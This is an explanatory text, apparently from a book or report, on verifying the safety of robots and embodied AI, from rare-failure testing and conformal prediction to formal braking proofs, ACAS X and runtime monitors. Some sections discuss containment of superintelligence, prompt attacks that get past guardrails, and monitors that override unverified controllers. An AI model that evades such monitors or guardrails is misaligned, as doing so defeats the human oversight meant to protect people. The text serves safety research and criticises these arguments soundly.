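In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments, using only the small part of the data in which a crash was possible. In the basic experiment, the car under test drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. Natural traffic led to a crash in about 16 of every 100 million runs, and the altered traffic in about 3 of every 1,000. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, they needed 190 million runs with natural traffic but on average 91,000 with the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments,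 the altered traffic made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. This reduces Δ_robot, because the test uses the car's real steering and brakes.

In one version of the study's training, the network learned from the same altered traffic it was generating, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had also run more than 200 million tests with natural traffic. A manufacturer who uses importance sampling to avoid those runs would have nothing to compare the result with.

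These speed-ups also don't reduce Δ_homes or its equivalent for roads. The 2021 traffic model was based on highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, in daylight and on dry roads. Even a precise crash rate calculated from it doesn't apply to a wet road at night.

The method has since spread beyond cars. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that certifies industrial equipment, recommends it for AI systems with bodies in general. Testers first find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions with an approximate model that needs little computation, then draw more of their tests from the region where failures are likely.

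Traffic engineers can also use near misses to estimate how often rare crashes happen. They measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, where a time of zero or less means a crash. Under certain conditions, the most extreme of many independent measurements follow a known family of curves, so engineers fit such a curve to the closest calls and calculate how often the time would reach zero. This method needs no crash data, but real traffic often doesn't meet the conditions, and a small error in the fit can change the estimate greatly.

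### Conformal prediction

A robot can also use statistics while it is running to estimate how reliable its predictions are. Zheng and colleagues list conformal prediction among the techniques for this. It gives any predictor, however poor, a proven error rate without requiring knowledge of how the predictor works.

Suppose a neural network in the care robot predicts where the woman will be one second from now. The maker records n past predictions, known as the calibration set, and measures how far each was from where she went. The robot then makes a new prediction, whose error nobody knows yet. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities, the new error is equally likely to have any rank when all n + 1 errors are sorted by size. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore at least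 k/(n + 1).

To be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, the maker sets k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the robot draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position and stays out of it. A theorem guarantees that the woman will be inside the circle at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

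However, k can't be larger than n, because there are only n recorded errors to choose from. This requires

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which is the same as n ≥ 1/α − 1

For an error rate of 5 per cent, 19 recorded cases are enough, but for one in a million the maker needs 999,999. With fewer, the only circle that satisfies the theorem has an infinite radius, so the robot can't leave its dock. Conformal prediction therefore needs little data for moderate error rates, but for rare failures it needs about as much as ordinary testing.

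Even at a 5 per cent error rate, the woman will be outside the circle about 1,800 times an hour if the robot predicts ten times a second, though she will seldom be in danger. The maker can get a guarantee for each trip by recording only the largest error on it, but then 19 cases require 19 trips. The guarantee is also an average over situations. If the woman walks normally 90 per cent of the time and stumbles the rest, the circle could contain her every time she walks normally but only half the time she stumbles. It would still contain her 95 per cent of the time overall, but every error would occur when she most needs the robot to keep clear.

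### When people adapt to the machine

All these theorems depend on a distribution. Importance sampling gives the risk under the distribution P that the designers assumed, and conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the recorded ones. People may stop behaving as the distribution describes once they get used to the machine.

After a month with the robot, the woman has learned that it stops for her, so she no longer looks before leaving the bathroom. She now steps out in front of it on one trip in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, which makes her risk ten times what the maker calculated. The estimate from the 10,000 simulated runs was correct for how she behaved before the robot arrived. More runs would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of ten.

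Conformal prediction has the same weakness, and the robot itself can trigger it. Once the robot starts keeping 40 centimetres away from her predicted position, she may walk differently, and the errors recorded earlier would then no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. The maker can record new errors and recalibrate, but that will change the robot's distance, and she may change her walk again.

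Defenders of guarantees can answer that nobody needs to assign probabilities to her habits. Designers can treat her behaviour as adversarial within limits. They assume that she does whatever is worst for the robot, as long as it stays within a set H of possible behaviours, and prove that

R(h) < θ for every behaviour h in H

Then, as long as her new habits are still in H, it doesn't matter why she changed them. Dalrymple and colleagues' sound over-approximation follows the same idea, and so does the corridor rule, which allows for a person moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

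This works well for physical movement. A person's top speed hardly changes when a robot moves in, and it is much easier to check than how often she looks before leaving the bathroom. Designers can still use probabilities for things that don't react to the robot's presence, such as sensor noise and brake wear, which the maker can measure on a test bench.

The usefulness of the result depends on the limits in H. If H allows her to step out in front of the robot on up to one trip in 1,000, the proven bound on the risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate. If H sets no limit on how often she does it, the bound is one in ten, so the robot has to slow down at every door she might come through. Sampling alone can't prove that no behaviour in H is worse than the ones tried, so that claim needs a formal proof.

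The limits are assumptions too. A grandson who runs down the corridor at 4 metres per second falls outside an H that limits speed to 2. Raising the limit to 4 would cover him, but the robot would then need about 4 metres of clear space to drive at full speed, which many corridors don't have.

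## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs of alignment?

A guarantee about a robot that holds no matter what the people around it do requires a formal proof. Some researchers argue that mathematicians ruled out such proofs decades ago. Most of their arguments go back to a 1953 theorem by the logician Henry Gordon Rice on what one program can determine about another.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

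In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each proved that no general procedure solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a new program that runs H on a copy of its own text, loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case after a finite time.

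Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that a semantic property, meaning one that depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as whether the program has at most 100 states, which a computer can check by counting them (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

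"Never harms a person" is a semantic property if harm depends on the commands that a program sends to the motors. Suppose the maker of the care robot had a checker that read any robot program and its input and always answered correctly whether the program would harm someone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, showed how to turn such a checker into a solution of the halting problem:

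1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a robot program that runs T on I with the motors off and then, if T stops, swings the arm into the nearest person.
3. Run the checker on this robot program.

A robot program could run a program T on an input I with the motors off, then turn them on and harm someone only if T stops. A checker that could tell whether any robot program is harmful would therefore determine whether T stops on I. No program can do that for every T and I, so the checker can't exist.

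So no algorithm decides correctly, for every program, whether it ever harms a person. But people can still prove the answer for some programs. If T repeats one instruction forever, anyone can see that the arm will never swing. The stopping theorem for the corridor is also about one program in one world model, so Rice's theorem doesn't affect it.

In any proof system that proves only true statements, some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness. If they all had one, a computer could settle whether T stops by running T while searching for a proof that the robot program is harmless, because eventually either T would stop or a proof would turn up. But the maker of a care robot doesn't have to build one of the programs that lack a proof.

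In the autumn of 2026, the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that mathematics makes it impossible to guarantee safe AI. It cited research in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gave no author, title or date. The article may be describing Rice's 1953 paper rather than a new study, since that paper appeared in the same journal and the only dated results in the article are Rice's theorem and a quantum search algorithm from 1996.

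The article's account of Rice's theorem is roughly right, but it wrongly adds that scientists have given up on proving safety and use only limited tests. It also describes computing time as an obstacle. At the speed it assumes, about a billion routes a second, a computer would need 77 years to try every route between 20 cities. Six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations, but at that speed a computer could check them all in a thousandth of a second, though real systems have many more settings.

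### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) consider machines far more intelligent than people. They assume that such a machine can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one operation that harms people. To contain it, a control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. This requires an algorithm that can decide whether any given program will do harm. No such algorithm can exist, so they conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

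The conclusion depends on the words "and let it act otherwise". The maker could reject every program that contains a command to swing the arm at a person. This rule would never let that command through, but it would sometimes reject a harmless program, because T would have run forever and the arm would never have moved. The theorem doesn't rule out a check whose only errors are rejections of harmless programs.

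A robot's controller also doesn't need to be able to run every possible program. The braking rule in the corridor only compares a distance with 0.40 metres. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that machines meant to deal with epidemics or poverty can't accept such restrictions. That may be true, but it's a judgement about what such machines need that the theorem doesn't establish. Bringing tea is more like scheduling trains than dealing with poverty, although a care robot that runs on a general-purpose language model is harder to classify.

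They also use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard even tiny programs are to predict. The puzzle is to find, among the simplest possible computers with a given number of states, the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can solve it for every number of states. In 2016 the record for five states belonged to a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. People can thus solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, although this one took decades and the six-state case is still open.

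### Verifiers that reject some safe systems

Gumbau Mezquita describes the choice as a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it approves every safe one, and tractable if it finishes in a reasonable time. No verifier can be all three for every program. Engineers usually give up completeness. For example, the maker could approve only controllers built around the stopping rule, and so reject many others that are safe. A verifier that rejected everything would also be sound and fast, so a verifier is useful only if it approves some useful robots.

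Another reply is that real computers are finite. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a controller with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs without new input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a computer could therefore settle any question about the controller's behaviour by exhaustive search. A controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, but one with 125 kilobytes has a million bits and more possible states than any computer could ever visit.

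Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed, finite system, but objects that this takes too long in the worst case. He also objects that no algorithm can certify safety for all possible finite machines at once, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The maker of a care robot sells a few models and knows their hardware, so it doesn't need a certificate that covers all possible machines.

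The objection is stronger for a system that rewrites its own program, because nobody knows in advance which programs will need a safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. His proof assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A designer can avoid such a rule by having the robot keep its old program unless an update comes with a checked proof of safety. He counts this restriction as a loss of generality, which is fair because the robot will miss some good updates.

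He also argues that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But checking a finished proof takes much less ability than finding one, and a small program can do it.

### Does it help if the machine always halts?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describes a design that starts from a few components with proved properties and combines them only in ways that preserve those properties. This gives infinitely many systems that are provably aligned by construction, although most possible systems are not among them.

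Ordinary neural networks halt because they perform a fixed number of operations for each input. If the input has L bits, a computer can in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply a judge function that returns "true" for acceptable outputs. This is feasible for a 10-bit distance reading, which has 1,024 possible values, but impossible in practice for a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

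For such cases, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on every output while the system operates and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. The care robot could stay still, for example, instead of handing over the hot cup. This method requires an acceptable output in every situation, and a physical machine may not always have one. If the woman is leaning on the robot's arm as she gets up, both moving and staying still could hurt her. The designers would have to prove that the robot never enters a situation where it has no safe action, which is a proof about an invariant and has little to do with halting.

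An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want only around 32 final states so that specialists can examine each one.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Consider a robot program that reads a number n, runs T for n steps with the motors off, and swings the arm only if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless for every n only if T never stops, so a checker that could decide whether such programs are harmless would again solve the halting problem. The designers must limit the inputs as well as the running time. Even then, there can be too many cases to search. If a care robot takes ten readings a second for a day, each with 1,024 possible values, the number of possible histories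 has about 2.6 million digits.

The corridor proof avoids this search. It shows that any single step leaves the robot able to stop, which covers every sequence of steps, including endless ones. A robot can therefore be provably safe without ever halting. Halting also doesn't make a robot safe, since it could halt immediately after scalding someone. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes alignment decidable and doesn't guarantee it. They also assume a judge function that already encodes human values, and writing that function is the harder part of alignment. A time limit is still useful because a braking command has to arrive in time to work.

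### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem rather than Rice's theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement. Vassilev studies guardrails, the filters and rules that stop an AI system from acting on forbidden prompts, and models them as a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof.

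The proof in Vassilev's preprint uses statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. As n grows, the only part of this program that gets longer is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits. If it printed a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have output that prompt, and the proved statement would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof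 of the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. He says in a NIST press release that no finite set is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", and Help Net Security repeated the claim in the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

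But the theorem doesn't support this conclusion. The statements that the checker can't prove are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. If the care robot accepts only the commands "tea", "lunch", "post" and "stop", its guardrails are finite and no wording gets past them. Blocking every harmful request while still accepting ordinary language is much harder and may be impossible. Successful attacks on robots controlled by language models are evidence of this difficulty, but Vassilev's theorem doesn't prove that it can't be done.

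His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails after each one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The braking rule limits that damage because it applies to the robot's motion whatever prompt started it.

### Problems that are decidable but expensive

Some arguments instead concern how much computation verification requires. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, asks whether an AI system can check that it has understood its own instructions. In Young's simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the system must find a combination that satisfies all the constraints. With 50 such terms, there are about a million billion combinations. Young reports a proof that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as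 a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

NP-complete problems are decidable, and many practical instances are easy to solve. The result makes it unlikely that any method is both fast and always right, but it doesn't show that a care robot's instructions are among the hard cases. The maker can also write the instructions with fewer ambiguous terms.

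Young's other argument is that no specification of "harm" can be complete. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and let I be what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain O is, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that whenever H(O) is above zero,

I(O;I) < H(O)

The two quantities differ by H(O|I), the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Young assumes that some does by treating harm as external to the specification and dependent on context. This assumption is plausible for "harm" in general but fails for narrower concepts. For example, a specification can completely capture whether the robot has touched a wall, even though this is uncertain in advance.

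A low score on this measure also doesn't mean that a robot is dangerous. Suppose that offering the woman her pills again after a refusal is harmful half the time, so that H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that is right in 90 per cent of both kinds of case captures 0.53 bits. One that forbids every repeated offer captures 0 bits, because it gives the same answer each time, but a robot that follows it never makes a harmful offer. The missing information makes the robot less helpful, because the woman may miss pills that she would have accepted the second time.

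Young suggests relying on physical limits when the specification fails. For example, hardware can restrict a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Limiting a motor's power doesn't help determine whether a repeated offer is harmful, but it can make one assumption in the corridor proof more reliable.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication alignment would take. In his model N agents, both people and AI systems, have to agree on M objectives. They begin with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' estimates of its value very probably differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

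M × N² × log(1/ε)

If the woman, her daughter, her doctor and the robot have to agree on 10 questions to within 0.01, they need about 1,100 bits, leaving out the constant factor. For 10,000 agents and 1,000 questions, the total is about 660 billion bits, or 66 million yes-or-no answers from each agent. If every possible state of the world needed its own objective, M would grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe a state.

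Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, so the problem is decidable. But the upper bound on the resources it needs grows with the number of possible states, and the agents in the model have unlimited computing power. In slides for a 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, he reports that for agents with limited computing power, the current bound can exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. These bounds describe the worst case, and people who already agree on most things may need far fewer resources.

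Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values for each setting, such as keeping the system under human control, and concentrating tests on dangerous situations. A care robot needs agreement about pills, privacy and acceptable risk, but not about most other ethical questions. Agreement in his sense is also not enough for alignment. The daughter, the doctor and the robot could all agree that the pills are harmless and all be wrong. A robot whose estimates match the woman's might also not act on them.

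## What has been proved about machines that move?

The undecidability theorems don't rule out proofs about particular machines, and researchers have completed such proofs for cars, aircraft and wheeled robots. Many of these proofs extend the corridor argument, in which the care robot is safe as long as it has room to stop. The robot in that argument had a fixed top speed, but a car can speed up between two decisions, so its rule has to leave enough room for that acceleration as well as for stopping.

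### The braking proof

Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v towards an obstacle d metres away. It can brake at rate b, it accelerates at most at A, and it makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. Under the rule in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), it may accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Otherwise it has to brake. The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle would need if it accelerated as hard as it could until its next decision and then braked:

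1. In ε seconds of acceleration it covers εv + Aε²/2 metres.
2. Its speed rises to v + Aε.
3. Stopping from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres, which multiplies out to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Adding the distances in steps 1 and 3 gives the formula.

The invariant is that the vehicle can still stop in time, or d > v²/(2b). If the vehicle accelerates under the rule, the invariant still holds at the next decision, because the rule allows acceleration only when there will be enough room left to stop. It also holds if that decision comes early, because the vehicle has travelled less far and gained less speed. Braking preserves the invariant for the same reason as in the corridor, and a stopped vehicle can stay where it is, so d never reaches zero.

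At 10 metres per second, with braking b = 5 m/s², acceleration A = 2 m/s² and a control interval ε = 0.1 s, the vehicle needs 10 + 1.4 × 1.01 = 11.4 metres to accelerate for one more interval and still stop in time. On a wet floor that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 21.8 metres. If its program still uses the dry-floor figure, the program allows it to accelerate with only 11.4 metres left. A tenth of a second later, it is 10.4 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10.2 metres per second. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at √(10.2² − 2 × 2.5 × 10.4), or about 7 metres per second.

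The proof holds for all permitted values of b, A and ε, so the maker can set b to 2.5 without redoing the proof. But ε needs some upper limit. Without one, the program might never run again, so no distance would be enough.

The robot in the 2016 study also steers. The model lets it choose any arc and tests the rule against any obstacle, including the nearest. The model doesn't specify how the robot picks among the permitted movements, so the proof applies to any route planner that obeys the rule.

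As in the corridor, the rule can allow for people who move. The vehicle in the example takes up to 2.14 seconds to stop, so a person walking at 2 metres per second increases the distance the vehicle needs from 11.4 to 15.7 metres. The resulting guarantee, called passive safety, is that the vehicle never touches anyone while the vehicle is moving.

### Proofs about hybrid systems

A vehicle with a computer on board is a hybrid system. Its position and speed change continuously, while its program changes the acceleration in jumps. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain how to reason about both at once with differential dynamic logic, in which a formula can contain a whole program, including differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that program α can reach. In this notation the braking theorem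 is

d > v²/(2b) → [((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*] d > 0

The condition on the left is the starting situation. Inside the square brackets, ∪ lets the vehicle choose between braking and accelerating, but it can accelerate only if it passes the test "?safe", the braking rule. The curly brackets contain the physics, in which the distance shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at rate a, for at most ε seconds. The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The arrow and the final d > 0 make the formula a guarantee of the usual form: if the starting condition holds, the distance is above zero after every run of the program and its surroundings, which are both inside the square brackets.

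KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are programs that help people prove such formulas. The user usually supplies the invariant, and the prover must then show that it holds at the start, that one cycle preserves it, and that it implies d > 0. Solving the equations of motion reduces these three claims to inequalities between polynomials over the real numbers. Such inequalities are decidable, meaning an algorithm can always settle whether they hold, but the computing time grows steeply with the number of variables.

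Models of a steering robot normally describe its direction with sines and cosines, which can make the arithmetic undecidable. The ground-robot study avoids them by describing the direction as a vector that changes according to its own differential equation.

### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the ACAS X system to prevent collisions between airliners. If another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot how to change the climb or descent, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It picks this advice from a large table of scores, which a computer optimised to avoid near collisions without alerting pilots too often. In a near collision, two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

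Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found the table too big to verify directly, so they worked out a safe region for each piece of advice: the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will never have a near collision. They proved in KeYmaera that the regions are correct, then checked whether the table's advice fell inside them. The proof assumes that the sensors are exact, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a few seconds with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

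The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, about 15 billion of them (2.3 per cent) are counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice is outside the safe region although some other advice would be inside it. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no advice is provably safe, for example because two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

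Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted these cases separately for the roughly 196 billion points at which the pilot had received no earlier advice. With a similar delay, they found about 15 billion counterexamples and nearly 12 billion points without any provably safe advice. These counts can't be read as shares of real flights, because the designers spaced the points more closely where encounters are dangerous.

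In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, the pilot would pass about 1,000 feet above it. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the other aircraft keeps descending, and 22 seconds later they pass only 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving it.

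Most counterexamples are less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice every second and often corrects itself in time. The 2016 study therefore proved a second theorem, under which advice counts as safe if a later correction could still prevent a near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions about how quickly and sharply the pilot reacts. In one, both aircraft are descending and the table's advice to the pilot is to keep descending. By the time a correction takes effect, even the strongest descent ACAS X can advise is too weak, though early advice to climb would have worked.

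These studies proved that the safe regions are correct, but they did not prove that ACAS X is safe. In flight the system interpolates between the points in its table, and the check covered only the points, so Jeannin and colleagues call the check a thorough test and not a verification. The developers had independently found one of the flaws in simulations. But a simulation covers only the encounters that someone runs, whereas the check went through every entry in the table, which took eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. The regions can be reused for later versions, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how the safety proof carries over when someone replaces the formula for a region with an equivalent one that is easier to compute.

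The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is weak, because its pilot may also be trying to get out of the way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which the two pilots choose their actions independently. It proves that, under certain conditions, the first pilot has a strategy that prevents a near collision whatever the other does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more manoeuvrable in every respect.

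These proofs hold only if the first pilot follows the system's advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the earlier system, TCAS, and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. A proof that assumes compliance would not have covered that flight. The proofs also don't cover the neural networks that researchers have tried in place of the table in ACAS Xu, the version of the system for drones.

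### Reachability analysis

A person can guess the invariant for a vehicle on a straight road. For machines where that is too hard, reachability analysis computes it. The analysis starts from the states that count as failures and works backwards to find every state from which even the machine's best actions can't prevent failure under the worst disturbances the model allows. The machine can stay safe if it starts in any other state. For the vehicle, those are the states in which it can still stop, d > v²/(2b).

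In the Hamilton–Jacobi version, named after an equation from mechanics, the computer gives each state a value. This value is the smallest margin of safety the machine will have from then on if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are at their worst. A positive value means the machine can stay safe.

Researchers usually calculate these values on a grid, and the size of the grid is the main obstacle. With 100 points for each variable, a vehicle described by its distance and speed needs 10,000 points. A humanoid robot with 20 joints has 40 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so it needs 10⁸⁰ points, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

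In *Rethinking Robot Safety*, Chen (2026) therefore approximates the values for humanoids. Approximation inevitably introduces errors, so Chen adds an algorithm for moments when the robot can't satisfy all its collision constraints at once. With this algorithm, a real humanoid avoided collisions while doing tasks in cluttered surroundings. But a positive value no longer proves that the robot is safe, because the approximated value could be wrong.

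### Control barrier functions

The braking rule offers the vehicle only two options, and a robot that alternates between full acceleration and full braking would be an uncomfortable companion. A control barrier function allows smoother corrections. It is a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe, so the safe set consists of all x with h(x) ≥ 0. The machine may give only commands that satisfy

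dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge of the safe set it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If the machine starts inside the safe set, it therefore stays there.

A safety filter applies this condition to commands from any other controller. If a command u₀ satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, it sends the closest command that does:

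minimise (u − u₀)² over all commands u for which dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

Take the vehicle again at 10 metres per second on a dry floor, with h = d − v²/(2b). For this h, the condition on the acceleration a works out as

a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and an obstacle 12 metres away, h is 2 and the limit is −4. If the driver's program commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the filter makes the vehicle brake at 4 instead. At 24 metres the limit is 2, so the command passes unchanged, but any closer and the filter starts to hold the vehicle back, long before the braking rule would. With α = 10, the filter would not intervene until 11.4 metres, about where the braking rule does, and would then brake harder.

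The difficult part is finding an h for which some permitted command always satisfies the condition. Setting h = d doesn't work, because the distance falls at the current speed v whether or not the vehicle is braking. For a complicated robot, finding a suitable h can be as hard as calculating the reachable states.

The condition also has to hold at every moment, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. The filter predicts dh/dt from a model of the robot, and a shove or a worn joint can make that prediction wrong. Designers can still prove a weaker statement, that h never falls below −γ, where γ grows with the size of the disturbance. They can add a margin of γ to the safe set, but they need to know how strong a shove can be to choose its size.

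### Robots near people

According to a seminar notice from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, Aaron Ames of Caltech pioneered control barrier functions, which have been tested on ground vehicles, drones, aircraft and humanoid robots. The Caltech researchers are particularly concerned with people who work beside humanoids or pass near them, according to a Czech report in Novinky.cz, *Aby neohrožovali lidi. Vědci pohyby robotů hlídají matematikou* (2026).

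Such a robot can't rely on a list of obstacles prepared in advance. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) builds h from what the robot currently senses. The program turns the sensor's cloud of points into a map of the occupied space, then calculates a smooth function from the map and uses it as h in two filters, the first of which looks ahead. If the woman leaves a chair in the corridor, h changes as soon as the chair appears on the map. If the sensor misses the thin legs of her walking frame, h is positive where it should be negative, and the filters will let the robot drive into them.

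A camera fixed to the body also sees only one region at a time. In a student project described in Caltech's *Session G Abstracts*, a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, turns its head separately from its body to follow a moving target while a barrier-function filter steers the body around obstacles.

*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) applies the filter during training instead. The robot learns by trial and error in a program that corrects its unsafe actions and rewards safer ones. After training, a G1 avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in real surroundings with no filter running. A robot that has learned the constraints doesn't need constant correction, which tends to make robots overcautious. But the theorem about barrier functions applies only to commands that satisfy its condition, and nothing ensures that they do once the filter is off. The evidence that the trained robot is safe is then a record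 of trials, to which the 3/n rule applies. Even if it climbed 300 flights of stairs without falling, it could still fall on as many as one flight in a hundred.

Filters that stay on also let people change the constraints later. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a controller that imitates human movements and accepts new constraints after training, both on the planned motion and on the forces behind it. A family that buys a glass cabinet could add it to the constraints without retraining the robot.

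Some tasks require contact, so the safe set has to limit force instead of distance. A care robot, for example, has to touch someone to help them out of a chair. According to MIT EECS's *Differentiable Conservative Separating Axis Theorem (DCSAT)* (2026), a control system developed at MIT lets soft robots deform and touch people while staying within such limits.

Hardware demonstrations show that these methods can run fast enough on real machines, which a proof on paper can't show, but they are weak evidence about how often the methods fail. Perception errors are one likely cause of failure, although proofs can allow for them to a limited extent. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes proofs for lane tracking and aircraft landing that hold as long as perception errors stay within a known range.

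### The Simplex design

Controllers that people can verify tend to be simple and cautious, while those that make a robot useful are often too complex to verify. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design, which combines both kinds. It let engineers try new control software on a running machine without having to trust it.

The design has an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller and a runtime monitor, a component that watches the running system and triggers a fallback when a condition or assumption fails. The proof goes as follows:

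1. The designers find a set of states from which the backup provably keeps the machine safe.
2. Before each command from the main controller, the monitor works out every state the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If all of them lie in the set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over.
4. The machine therefore never leaves the set while the main controller is in charge, and the backup keeps it safe after that.

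This argument holds however the main controller works, even if it is a neural network or full of mistakes. For the vehicle, the backup is braking, the set is d > v²/(2b), and the monitor's test is the braking rule. If a route planner commands acceleration 11 metres from a wall, the monitor applies the brakes instead.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for ACAS X, in which a monitor would check the table's choice against the safe regions and replace it if necessary. The table would still provide its well-tuned advice in most encounters.

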